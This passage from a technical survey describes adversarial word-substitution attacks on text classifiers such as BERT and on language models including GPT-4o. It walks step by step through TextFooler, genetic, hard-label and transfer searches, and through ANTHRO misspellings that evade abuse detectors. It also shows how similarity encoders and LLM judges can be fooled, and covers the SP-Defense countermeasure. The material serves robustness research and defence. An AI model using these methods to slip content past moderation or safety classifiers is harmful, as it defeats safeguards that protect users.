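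The resulting attack, TFAdjusted or TF-adj, searches in the same way as TextFooler. The table compares the two attacks on BERT and shows what happens when TF-adj drops one of its constraints:

| | IMDB | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1–5), TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning preserved (1–5), TF-adj | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Texts with added grammar errors, TextFooler | 52.8% | 61.2% | 28.3% |
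| Attack success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Attack success rate, TF-adj | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| TF-adj without the word-vector constraint | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| TF-adj without the sentence constraint | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| TF-adj without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

The stricter rules cut the success rate by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. The word-vector constraint accounts for most of the drop, and the grammar check has little effect. Judges also found TF-adj's texts harder to spot; their accuracy was 58.8%. Some changes still flipped the prediction under the stricter rules. For example, changing "skip the film" to "skip the films" turned a negative prediction positive.

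Loose constraints also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but when Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better.

A strict threshold also rejects good substitutes, and the study did not measure how many valid flips TF-adj discarded, so it would be wrong to conclude that more than 70% of TextFooler's results were invalid. BERT's resistance to synonym swaps that preserve meaning is therefore somewhere between the levels the two success rates suggest.

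A more direct correction is to have people check the altered texts and count only the valid ones. If an attack changes the prediction for 90% of texts and readers accept 60% of those altered versions, it has found valid flips for 54% of the texts. That figure is a minimum, because a longer search might find valid flips for some of the others. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) applied this kind of check to whole statements that people and language models had rewritten to mislead a text classifier. A separate group of 349 people judged whether the statements fitted summaries of the originals. The researchers then dropped the 70 lowest-rated of the 293 human rewrites, but none of the models' rewrites, before measuring the effect on the classifier.

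### Fooling the similarity model

Few attacks can afford a human check at every step, so most leave the judgement to a sentence encoder, which is itself a neural network that makes mistakes. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, works out the consequence. Let S(x, x') now stand for the encoder's similarity score and ε for the threshold. The attack succeeds when

f(x') ≠ f(x) and S(x, x') ≥ ε.

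If the similarity measure S is wrong about the meaning, the target classifier's new prediction may be correct. Morris calls a text that fools S a second-order adversarial example, whatever the target classifier predicts. In his example, an attack changes "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The target classifier correctly predicts that the new sentence contradicts the one it is paired with, but the similarity score stays high, so the attack counts the new prediction as an error.

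To test how easily similarity models can be fooled, Morris attacked two of them directly by replacing at least three words with antonyms from WordNet. An attack succeeded if the similarity stayed above the threshold. He also ran an ordinary synonym attack on nine classifiers, using the same similarity models as constraints. A good similarity model allows many synonym swaps before it starts to allow antonym swaps. Morris varied the threshold, plotted one success rate against the other, and measured the area under the curve, scaled so that the best possible score is 1.

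The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, scored between 0.38 and 0.73. BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token, scored between 0.29 and 0.59 and did worse in all nine settings, though by only 0.001 in one. This was surprising, because BERTScore matches human ratings of machine translations more closely. Evidently, a metric that is accurate on ordinary text may not be accurate on text an attack has selected.

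At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack, and Morris infers that most published adversarial examples may be genuine errors by the target classifier. This inference is shaky because the ratio compares two different attacks and doesn't measure what share of an ordinary attack's texts are invalid. Antonyms can also cancel out, as when "loved the good parts" becomes "hated the bad parts". Morris cites the earlier re-evaluation as showing that people found the meaning preserved about 65% of the time, but that study reported average ratings, and 65% corresponds to a rating of 3.28 out of 5, not to a share of texts.

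The same similarity threshold is looser for long texts, because changing one word barely moves the vector of a long review. TextFooler compensates by comparing only a window of 15 words around each change. Li and colleagues found that similarity fell by less than 2% as they enlarged BERT-Attack's candidate sets, and concluded that the candidates were all reasonable. The stable score is weak evidence of that, because they measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder on texts in which only a few words had changed.

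### Spellings that people really use

Most of the misspellings that character attacks use never occur outside research. Le and colleagues addressed this problem with ANTHRO, an attack that takes its candidate spellings from real writing. They collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from 18 million sentences, many of which came from hateful or abusive comments.

ANTHRO finds variants of a word by sound. It extends Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames. Soundex keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO's version also treats look-alikes such as "0" and "O" as the same character, and it can keep more than one opening letter. A spelling is a candidate if it has the same code as the target word and is within a set edit distance of it. For example, "dirrrty" is a candidate for "dirty" at a distance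 of two.

Le and colleagues tested how realistic other attacks were by generating altered spellings of offensive words and looking for them in real comments. On Reddit, they counted a spelling only if at least 50 commenters had used it.

| Attack | Found on Reddit | Found in 34 million news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |
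| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |

ANTHRO leads partly because its spellings came from similar sites, but the other attacks' low figures don't depend on that. VIPER, which adds accents to letters, changed nearly every prediction of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on three abusive-text detection tests. When the researchers stripped accents from the input, its success rate fell to between 5% and 17%. Converting look-alike characters as well cut DeepWordBug's success rate from between 38% and 52% to 6% or less. With a spelling corrector added, ANTHRO still succeeded on 80% to 91% of the texts, and TextBugger on 57% to 68%. A tester who omits such routine cleaning may report weaknesses that a deployed filter doesn't have.

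When people compared the two strongest attacks side by side, they more often judged ANTHRO's version closer to the original meaning and more likely to have been written by a person. But a realistic change can still alter the meaning, as with "democRATs" in ANTHRO's collection, which adds an insult to a neutral word. If the classifier detects abuse, the insult could change the text's correct class, and comparing the words by sound or edit distance would not reveal this.

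### Language models as judges of meaning

Some recent studies use a large language model to judge whether a change preserves the meaning. On ordinary edits, the best models match people's judgments about as well as people match each other's. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested this on pairs of reviews that five workers had already labelled. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b matched the majority in 92% of pairs on whether each aspect of the review had stayed the same. A single worker matched the majority of the other four in 90% to 91%. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, matched the majority in 77% to 84%, and most of its mismatches were changes it reported that the workers had not seen.

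Two other studies report similar results for altered prompts and questions. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the judge's agreement with two annotators was 0.68 and 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.63. In *Brittlebench* (2026), the judge agreed with experts in 94% of cases on whether a change had removed information needed to answer a question.

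An acceptance rule can agree closely with human labels and still reject many valid edits. The rule in *Decodability Is Not Validity* rejected 84% of failed edits, and 94% of the pairs it accepted were correct. But it also rejected half of the edits that people considered correct, some of them for poor fluency or for changes that the human labels didn't cover. An attack constrained by such a rule would understate how easy the classifier is to flip. Judges can also score typos too low. The judge in *perturber* (2026), a service that generates altered texts, gave low marks to character edits even though a reader recovers the same meaning.

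There is less evidence for texts altered specifically to fool a classifier. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to check film reviews that five hard-label attacks had altered to fool BERT. GPT-4o classified 91.5% of the original reviews correctly, but the altered ones scored only 61% to 66% on a measure meant to show whether an attack succeeds by changing the meaning. The gap suggests that many of the changes affected the sentiment, unless the odd wording misled GPT-4o too.

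An attack that uses a language model as its constraint, like one that uses a sentence encoder, will tend to select the texts on which that model errs. The model's agreement with people on a random sample of edits is weak evidence of its accuracy on those texts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this gap in the related task of judging whether a model's output is harmful. Judges that agree closely with people on standard test sets did only slightly better than chance on adversarial cases.

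## Searching for a combination of changes that flips the prediction

Once an attack has candidate replacements for each word and constraints to filter them, it still has to find a combination of changes that flips the prediction. If a text has N words with M candidates each, every word has M + 1 options, including staying unchanged, so the text has (M + 1)^N versions. Excluding the original leaves (M + 1)^N − 1 altered texts, which is also the count in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*. For a 20-word sentence with ten candidates per word, that is about 6.7 × 10^20 texts, and trying them all at a thousand queries per second would take about 21 billion years. Allowing at most three changes still leaves more than a million texts.

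In the toy sentence, only "thin" and "charming" have candidates, two each, so there are 3² − 1 = 8 altered texts. The four single changes leave the sum at 0.1 or more, and three of the four double changes leave it at 0.4 or more. Only the combination of "slight" and "pleasant" flips the prediction, giving a sum of −0.1 and a probability of 0.475.

### TextFooler and greedy search

A greedy search makes the change that looks best at each step and never takes it back. TextFooler, which Di Jin and colleagues at MIT published in 2020, is the best-known example for text. It needs score access and works as follows:

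1. Query the target classifier with the original text and with each word deleted in turn, and rank the words by importance score.
2. Remove common function words, such as "the", from the list.
3. Take the highest-ranked word left and find its nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted word vectors.
4. Discard neighbours that have a different part of speech or that take the sentence-encoder similarity below a threshold.
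5. Query the classifier with each remaining candidate in place. If any of them flips the prediction, return the altered text most similar to the original and stop.
6. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the original class's probability most, provided it lowers it at all, and go back to step 3 for the next word. If no words are left, the attack has failed.

On the toy sentence, TextFooler would replace "charming" with "pleasant", then "thin" with "slight". It would use 11 queries: one for the original, six for the deletions and four for the candidates. Trying all eight altered texts would take fewer queries, but as texts get longer, trying every combination quickly comes to need more queries than TextFooler. For the 20-word sentence with ten candidates per word, TextFooler needs at most 1 + 20 + 200 = 221 queries.

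MIT Technology Review's *Software that swaps out words can now fool the AI behind Alexa* reprinted one of the TextFooler attack's examples: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier's interpretation changed completely.

*A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (Li and Yang, 2022) ran the released TextFooler code against BERT on 1,000 texts from each of three datasets. Accuracy fell from 87.8% to 13.6% on IMDB, from 95.6% to 6.6% on Yelp and from 94.2% to 12.5% on AG News. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because BERT is an older classifier and the code's loose constraints allowed many substitutions that changed the meaning of the text.

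Running time matters as well as the number of queries. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* reports that TextFooler took 17,268 seconds for 1,000 IMDB reviews, or about 17 seconds each. The paper's own attack, A2T, which combines gradient ranking with a lighter sentence encoder, took 5,988 seconds.

### Keeping several texts in play

A greedy search can fail when words interact. Suppose that a text has a sum of 0.6, as the toy sentence does, and that an attack may make two of three swaps, A, B and C. Alone, A lowers the sum by 0.3, and B and C lower it by 0.2 each. A and either of the others lower it by 0.5 together, but B and C lower it by 0.9, because the network responds to the two words as a phrase. A greedy search starts with A, the best single swap, so it only gets the sum down to 0.1 and misses the flip that B and C would produce.

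Beam search, which HotFlip uses, reduces this risk. A beam of two would keep A and one of the other swaps, then find B and C together at the next step. But beam search needs more queries. In the 20-word sentence, a beam of five needs up to 5 × 19 × 10 = 950 queries to choose the second change. HotFlip avoids most of these queries by using gradient estimates.

Genetic search keeps a population of altered texts. GeneticAttack, which Alzantot and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts from texts with one replacement each. It picks pairs of texts as parents, favouring those that already lower the correct class's probability, and builds a child by taking each word from one parent or the other. It then makes another random change to the child and repeats. A child can inherit one change from each parent even if no search would have chosen those changes one after the other.

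Particle-swarm search, which Zang and colleagues applied to text in 2020, also keeps a population, but it updates each member instead of combining pairs to make new ones. It stores the best version of each member so far and the best version found across the whole population. At every step, it copies some words from these two versions into each member and may also make a random change. Like genetic search, it can find combinations that a greedy search misses, but both methods have to query the classifier repeatedly for the whole population. A population of 60 over 20 generations takes 1,200 queries even if each member needs only one per generation.

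Li and Yang's figures for BERT show how large the difference in cost can be:

| | IMDB | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack, greedy | 13.6% | 6.6% | 12.5% |
| Accuracy under attack, genetic | 45.7% | 31.0% | 51.0% |
| Words changed, greedy | 6.1% | 13.9% | 22.0% |
| Words changed, genetic | 4.9% | 10.1% | 16.9% |
| Queries per text, greedy | 1,134 | 827 | 357 |
| Queries per text, genetic | 6,493 | 6,137 | 3,495 |

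Genetic search's much worse results in this table may not be due to the search method alone. Li and Yang ran the greedy attack themselves but took the genetic results from the BERT-Attack paper, and the two attacks use different constraints. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints, the genetic one did slightly better. The lower share of words changed may also be misleading, because if the average covers only successful attacks, a search that succeeds on fewer and easier texts will appear to make smaller changes.

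The comparison also depends on the classifier. For an LSTM on IMDB, *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) lists published success rates of 99.7% for TextFooler and 97.0% for GeneticAttack, with 10.0% and 14.7% of words changed, respectively. The gap in success almost disappears, and genetic search now changes more words. The only consistent advantage of greedy search is that it uses fewer queries, so it is the sensible default when queries are scarce.

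### When greedy search comes close to the best result

Lei and colleagues studied when a greedy search is sure to do well. They proved that finding the best combination is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the text. To prove this, they showed that an attack able to find the best combination could also solve subset sum, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

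The problem becomes easier if changes have diminishing returns. Let S be a set of word positions, and let f(S) be the highest score for the wrong class that an attack can reach by changing words only at those positions. The function f is submodular if, whenever X is a subset of Y and position i is outside Y,

f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y).

In other words, being allowed to change one more word helps at least as much early in the attack as later. Swaps B and C break this rule, since C lowers the sum by 0.2 on its own but by 0.7 after B.

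The function f also never decreases as S grows, because the attack may leave the extra words unchanged. These two properties guarantee that greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain. In the standard proof, the attack may change m words, the best m positions would give a score of f\*, and the greedy search has reached f(S).

1. Adding all m of the best positions to S would give a score of at least f\*.
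2. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of those positions to S separately sum to at least f\* − f(S).
3. At least one of them therefore gains (f\* − f(S))/m or more, and the greedy search picks a position at least that good.
4. Each step thus closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap. After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original gap remains, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%.

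A combination of changes can produce a large gain without flipping the prediction. In the toy sentence, a flip requires the sum to drop by more than 0.6, and the largest possible drop is 0.7. With m = 2, the proof guarantees only that greedy search achieves at least three-quarters of the largest drop, or 0.525, which isn't enough. Greedy search still finds the flip because the effects of the words in this example simply add together, so the best separate changes are also the best combination.

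Lei and colleagues proved that f is submodular for two simplified networks:

- **A word-level CNN** without dropout or a softmax layer. Its windows must not overlap, its output weights must all be zero or positive, and no candidate replacement may lower the response of any of its filters.
- **A recurrent network** whose memory is a single number. The weight on the previous state and the output weight must be positive, and the activation function must be non-decreasing and concave, so that it never rises more steeply as its input grows.

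In the toy classifier, "slight" raises the probability of the negative class by 0.047 on its own but by 0.050 after "pleasant". Leaving out the softmax matters because the two changes have exactly additive effects on the sum, but the softmax makes their combined effect on the probability slightly larger than the total of their separate effects.

The theorems cover neither BERT nor the networks in the paper's own experiments, which included an LSTM with 512 hidden units. The concavity condition also excludes standard activation functions such as ReLU and the sigmoid over their full range. Computing f(S) exactly means trying every combination of replacements at the positions in S, whereas TextFooler fixes each replacement once it has chosen it. The theorems therefore explain why greedy search might work well but guarantee nothing about the attacks that testers run.

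The practical method in the same paper goes some way towards handling interactions. It uses gradients to select up to five words at a time, then tries combinations of their replacements. Lei and colleagues compared it on a CNN with an ordinary greedy search and with a method that relies on the gradient estimate alone. Each attack could change up to 20% of the words:

| Attack success rate | Fake news | Spam | Yelp |
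|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate alone | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Greedy, one word at a time | 28.4% | 24.9% | 45.0% |
| Gradient-guided, up to five words at a time | 45.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% |

The five-word method also took about a quarter of the ordinary greedy search's time. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that part of its lead comes from leaving dropout on during the test, which is unusual. Dropout randomly disabled 5% of the CNN's units, so its output varied between queries. This noise can hide the effect of changing one word more easily than the effect of changing five. The lead might be smaller on a classifier that always gives the same output for the same text.

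The researchers also let the attack paraphrase whole sentences before it replaced words. When it could change 10% of the words in a Yelp review, it flipped about 5% of an LSTM's predictions. When it could first paraphrase up to 60% of the sentences, it flipped almost 60% of the predictions. In one long, enthusiastic review of a dog groomer, a single edit changed the prediction from 100% positive to 100% negative. The edit changed a sentence about prices to "The price is cheaper than some of the big names below".

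### Learning from earlier queries

Most attacks discard the results from one text before starting on the next. Li and Yang kept every query, including the failures, and trained a logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum classifier, to predict which queries would flip the prediction. They then used its weights to rank the words in new texts, in place of deletion queries. They also used the saved queries to find which replacement had lowered the probability most, and computed the direction from the original word's vector to the replacement's. For the next word, they tried only candidates in a similar direction.

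| | IMDB | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, greedy | 1,134 → 404 | 827 → 471 | 357 → 188 |
| Queries, genetic | 6,493 → 212 | 6,137 → 187 | 3,495 → 177 |
| Accuracy under attack, greedy | 13.6% → 13.4% | 6.6% → 2.7% | 12.5% → 12.2% |
| Accuracy under attack, genetic | 45.7% → 13.6% | 31.0% → 9.4% | 51.0% → 21.5% |

Li and Yang describe the reduction in queries as a factor of 3 to 30. The large factors come from the genetic attack, whose baseline they did not run themselves. For greedy search, the factor was between 1.8 and 2.8. On IMDB, the new ranking alone cut the greedy attack's queries to 430, while the directional rule alone cut them to 829, so most of the reduction comes from no longer deleting every word.

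Even a factor of two matters to an attacker who pays for queries or wants to avoid notice. Li and Yang estimated that 1,000 queries of 500 characters each to Google's text-analysis service would cost between $0.50 and $1. The method is less useful for attacking a single text, because it must first gather queries to learn from.

### Searching with only the predicted class

Under hard-label access, a change that brings the text closer to a flip looks the same as a change that does nothing. One solution is to replace many words at random until the prediction flips, then move the text back towards the original while keeping the flip. In the toy example, choosing at random among the eight altered texts would take eight tries on average to find "slight but pleasant". Two more queries, one restoring "thin" and the other restoring "charming", would both return "positive", showing that the flip needs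 both changes.

Ye, Miao and colleagues, in *Text Hoaxer*, turned the way back into a problem that gradients can guide. Their attack, TextHoaxer, represents each replacement by a vector pᵢ, which leads from the original word to its replacement in a space of word vectors. It looks for a text x' that still flips the prediction and makes the following quantity as small as possible:

−λ₁ · sim(x, x') + λ₂ · Σ‖pᵢ‖² + λ₃ · Σ|γᵢ|

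Here sim is a sentence encoder's similarity score, γᵢ is the size of pᵢ, and the λs are fixed weights. The first term rewards similar meaning, the second keeps each replacement close to the original word, and the third favours leaving words unchanged. From a random starting text that flips the prediction, TextHoaxer repeats these steps:

1. Add a small random vector to every pᵢ and turn the result into a text by choosing the synonym nearest to each new point. Insert the replacements in order, largest vector first, and stop as soon as the prediction flips.
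2. Compare the new text's similarity to the original with that of the current text. If similarity rose, the random step points in a good direction; if it fell, the opposite direction is better. Adjust the vectors accordingly.
3. Shrink the sizes γᵢ and set the smallest to zero, which restores those words.
4. Keep the most similar text found so far that flips the prediction.

The second step uses the gradient of the sentence encoder, which the attacker can run freely. The attack queries the target classifier only to check that a text still flips the prediction.

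Ye and colleagues compared TextHoaxer with HLBB, an earlier hard-label attack that uses genetic search, at 1,000 queries per text. Both started from the same random flips, so their success rates were identical. Against BERT on short film reviews, TextHoaxer changed 11.9% of the words, compared with 14.5% for HLBB, and had a higher similarity score (67.3% versus 62.5%). When people ranked the results of six attacks by similarity to the original, TextHoaxer and HLBB tied with an average rank of 3.39. The worst attack averaged 3.67, so readers saw little difference among the six.

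TextHoaxer may score higher on similarity partly because it optimises that score directly. Some of its published examples change the meaning of the text. In one, "an intense and effective film" became "a ponderous and effective film", which adds a criticism to a positive review.

Saxena's TextDecepter doesn't need a heavily altered starting text. It gets a finer signal out of hard labels by querying parts of the text:

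1. Submit each sentence separately and divide the sentences into those that receive the whole text's class and those that receive another.
2. Join the opposing sentences together and add supporting sentences until the combined passage returns to the original class. A sentence that achieves this alone ranks highest, followed by those that need one partner, then two, and so on.
3. Within the ranked sentences, order the words by part of speech, with adjectives ahead of adverbs.
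4. Accept a synonym if it flips the whole text. Failing that, accept it if it flips the sentence that contains it or one of the combined passages from step 2.
5. Once the whole text has flipped, restore every word whose replacement turns out to be unnecessary.

The combined passages help because they are close to the boundary between the classes. A synonym too weak to flip the prediction for the whole review may flip it for a combined passage, which shows that the synonym moves the prediction toward the other class. BERT's accuracy under attack on IMDB was 30.9% with the combined passages and 63.2% without them.

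TextDecepter flipped 65.0% of BERT's correct predictions on IMDB by changing 2.1% of words and making about 1,720 queries per text. TextFooler, which uses the probabilities, left BERT with much lower accuracy and used about a third fewer queries. TextDecepter also cut the accuracy of Google's cloud service on short film reviews from 76.4% to 16.6%, with 127 queries per text. In one example, replacing "beautiful" with "resplendent" in "strange and beautiful film" turned a positive prediction negative. Long texts could be a problem because the number of sentence combinations can double with each supporting sentence. Fifteen such sentences have 32,767 combinations, though the attack stops early if it finds influential sentences quickly.

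### Searching on other models

An attacker can avoid most queries to the target by searching on a surrogate, a different classifier that the attacker controls, and sending the target only the finished texts. This works if the changes transfer, that is, if they also flip the target's prediction. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) searched on four surrogates at once, because a change that weakens the predictions of several models is more likely to work on another.

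For each surrogate, the attack measures the margin, which is the probability of the correct class minus that of the strongest wrong class. It then takes a weighted sum of the four margins and tries to make it as low as possible. Nobody knows in advance which surrogate most resembles the target, so SEP-Attack runs the search with four sets of weights. It selects them by a sampling method that favours sets unlike one another. For each set, it repeats a cycle ten times:

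1. Rank the words by deletion and replace them with the synonyms that lower the weighted margin most, going past the permitted amount of change.
2. Restore original words, choosing each time the one whose return keeps the margin lowest, until the text is back within the limit.

This produces up to 40 altered texts. For each text, the attack also averages the margin over close variants, because a text that works on the surrogates only with one exact wording is less likely to transfer. It then sends the ten texts with the lowest averages to the target.

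The table shows success rates against BERT, with TextCNN, an LSTM and two models related to BERT as the surrogates. The other attacks queried BERT directly and had 100 queries per text instead of ten.

| Dataset | SEP-Attack, 10 queries | Best of six rivals, 100 queries | TextFooler, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 70.2% | 63.1% | 47.1% |
| AG News | 58.8% | 40.5% | 18.8% |
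| Yelp | 93.0% | 45.9% | 14.8% |
| IMDB | 99.1% | 45.4% | 7.1% |

The limit of 100 queries explains much of the gap on long texts. An IMDB review averages 215 words, so TextFooler would typically run out of queries before it had ranked all the words. SEP-Attack also needs four good surrogate classifiers for the same task, and its many queries to them aren't counted. The comparison is fair for an attacker who has these classifiers and can query the target only a few times, but it doesn't show that SEP-Attack would beat TextFooler at 1,000 queries.

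The more elaborate parts of the method seem to add little. On AG News, the full attack had a success rate of 58.8%, compared with 57.3% with random weights and 58.4% without the final selection. An older method that ran TextFooler on an ensemble of surrogates reached only 12.7%, so the gain more likely comes from the repeated replacing and restoring, and from the chance to submit ten different texts.

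The flips also transferred to commercial services. On 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack succeeded against Google's service 75.3% of the time, compared with 37.1% for the best rival. Against Alibaba's, the rates were 64.1% and 59.8%, a difference too small to mean much with only 100 reviews. Liu and colleagues also tested the attack on three language models released in 2024 or earlier: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. It succeeded 64% to 73% of the time on Yelp and 32% to 42% on AG News.

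### When the set of labels varies

The attacks described so far are designed for a target that picks one class from a fixed list. Some classifiers return several labels at once, and a language model may answer with a label that is not on the list, such as "happy" when the options include "joy". *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) handles both cases by training a surrogate model on broader categories.

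The TDOA attack collects the target's labels for 50 texts and converts each text and its labels into vectors. A clustering algorithm sorts these into three groups, which might roughly correspond to positive, negative and neutral emotions. A surrogate model learns to predict the group from the text. To alter a text, TDOA finds the group whose average vector is farthest from it, then replaces the words that most affect the probability of that group. It stops when the surrogate's prediction changes or when similarity to the original falls to 0.94. Aiming for the farthest group makes the target's detailed labels more likely to change too.

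When a classifier can give a text several labels, an attack may remove some and leave others, so Wang and colleagues measured success as the average share of the original labels that disappear. If "joy, surprise, love" becomes "joy", the score for that text is two-thirds. On Twitter messages labelled by BERT, TDOA scored 42.3% when it submitted one altered version of each text and 67.3% when it submitted five.

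The researchers also attacked two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and counted any change of label as a success. SST5 is a set of film-review sentences with five labels, from very negative to very positive.

| Attack success rate | GPT-4o, emotions | GPT-4.1, emotions | GPT-4o, SST5 | GPT-4.1, SST5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDOA, one version | 40.8% | 50.3% | 32.0% | 50.8% |
| TDOA, five versions | 63.7% | 75.2% | 56.1% | 80.7% |
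| CE Attack, 12 to 17 queries | 58.0% | 60.3% | 55.6% | 66.8% |

The query counts leave out the 50 labels that TDOA needs for training. These add a negligible number of queries per text across thousands of texts, but an attacker interested in a single text would need 51 queries rather than one. The success rates for SST5 also include small shifts, such as from "positive" to "very positive", on which human readers may disagree.

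Having GPT-4o paraphrase each text before classification weakened the attack by very different amounts. The one-version attack's success rate fell from 40.8% to 21.4% for GPT-4o on emotions, but only from 50.8% to 44.3% for GPT-4.1 on SST5.

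## Single words that flip many texts

The searches described so far work on one text at a time, but some words can flip many texts. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, found that many flips by existing attacks on BERT changed only one word. On MR, a set of short film reviews, this was true of 49% of TextFooler's flips and 66% of those by CLARE, an attack that takes its candidates from a language model. The same words also kept turning up. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly caused the classifier to label business news as technology news.

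### Measuring a word's power to flip

Xu and colleagues, most of them at MIT, define two measures. The flip capability of a word, κ, is the share of correctly classified sentences that the word can flip by replacing one of their words, at whichever position works best. The robustness of the classifier, ρ, is the share of all sentence–word pairs for which no position gives a flip. It follows that

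ρ = 1 − (the average of κ over the vocabulary).

The toy classifier can illustrate both, with the word "awful" added at a weight of −2.0. Suppose the vocabulary to be tested has only three words and the classifier gets all three sentences right:

| Sentence | awful (−2.0) | plot (0) | pleasant (+1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the plot is thin but charming" (positive) | flip | flip | no flip |
| "a charming and delightful film" (positive) | flip | no flip | no flip |
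| "the plot is thin but slim" (negative) | no flip | no flip | flip |
| κ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Five of the nine pairs give no flip, so ρ is 5/9, or 56%. The average κ is 4/9, as the formula requires.

In the example, "plot" has no weight and flips the first sentence only because it can replace "charming". The result, "the plot is thin but plot", is nonsense, but κ still counts it because κ ignores meaning and fluency. A word with a high κ can change many predictions, but some of the new predictions may be correct.

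ρ is also limited because it averages over words, while an attacker can choose the best one. Every sentence in the table has a word that flips it, so a thorough single-word attack would succeed on all of them even though ρ is 56%. In a vocabulary of 30,000 words, one word that flipped every sentence would lower ρ by only 0.003 percentage points.

### Estimating κ without trying every pair

A 30-word sentence and a 30,000-word vocabulary allow 900,000 substitutions, and a dataset may have 10,000 such sentences. Xu and colleagues estimate κ with an algorithm called EUBA, which handles each sentence as follows:

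1. Mask each position in turn, and compute the probability of the correct class and its gradient with respect to the mask's embedding.
2. Use the gradient to estimate the probability with each vocabulary word in place of the mask, much as HotFlip does from the original text.
3. Submit the substitutions to the classifier, starting with the lowest estimates, and stop after m failures in a row.
4. Go through the remaining words in order of how many other sentences of the same class they have flipped. Try each at its most promising position, and again stop after m failures in a row.

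EUBA counts only flips confirmed by running the classifier, so it can underestimate κ and overestimate ρ, but never the reverse. A larger m brings both estimates closer to the true values but takes longer.

To check the method, the researchers also tried every substitution for BERT, which took 197 hours on AG News and 115 hours on MR with one graphics processor. The exact ρ was 90.9% on AG News and 83.8% on MR, so the average word could flip 9.1% and 16.2% of the sentences, respectively. Each word in 95% of the vocabulary could flip at least 6.5% of the AG News sentences and 12.4% of the MR sentences. The strongest 0.1%, about 30 words, flipped up to 38.7% and 49.4%. Ordinary words probably cause many of these flips by replacing the word that the prediction depends on most, as "plot" does in the toy table.

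### SP-Attack

SP-Attack uses the 50 words with the highest κ. It places each one at every position in a sentence, samples from the resulting sentences, and queries the classifier until it has 50 flips or no candidates remain. It then returns the flip with the best combined score for similarity and fluency. Computing κ requires gradients, but running the attack requires only the predicted class. Xu and colleagues imagine an insider who computes the list and leaks it to outsiders.

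They tested BERT and distilBERT, a smaller version of it, on AG News, MR, SST-2 and a hate-speech dataset. SP-Attack succeeded on 73% to 94% of correctly classified texts, and in four of the eight settings it beat the best attack that could change several words. An attack counted as successful only if the sentence-encoder similarity was above 0.8. People then judged whether the altered texts kept their original label. Multiplying that share by the success rate gives a rough figure for valid flips of BERT's predictions:

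| Attack | AG News: success | Label kept | Valid flips | MR: success | Label kept | Valid flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 80% | 52% | 72.4% | 69% | 50% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 82% | 69% | 90.0% | 83% | 75% |
| SP-Attack | 82.7% | 87% | 72% | 93.5% | 93% | 87% |

By this estimate SP-Attack comes out ahead on both datasets, although CLARE had the higher raw success rate on AG News.

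### SP-Defense

SP-Defense trains the classifier further on sentences with one changed word and the original label. Some changes are random, and others are the substitutions estimated from gradients to be most damaging. A third kind uses words outside the classifier's vocabulary that are more than 2.7 times as frequent in another class, because some attacks use such words.

| Before → after, in % | ρ, training texts | ρ, test texts | SP-Attack success |
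|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 91.5 → 97.4 | 90.1 → 94.1 | 82.7 → 33.7 |
| BERT, MR | 86.4 → 99.8 | 77.2 → 83.1 | 93.5 → 61.8 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 74.7 → 90.0 | 76.6 → 80.5 | 82.1 → 68.8 |
| BERT, hate speech | 72.6 → 96.6 | 71.4 → 92.5 | 92.1 → 64.4 |
| distilBERT, AG News | 91.7 → 97.6 | 91.6 → 93.6 | 89.9 → 43.1 |
| distilBERT, MR | 85.6 → 99.8 | 72.7 → 79.6 | 73.2 → 73.4 |
| distilBERT, SST-2 | 75.8 → 88.3 | 74.3 → 80.2 | 85.1 → 73.0 |
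| distilBERT, hate speech | 73.8 → 96.9 | 72.9 → 91.6 | 94.2 → 68.4 |

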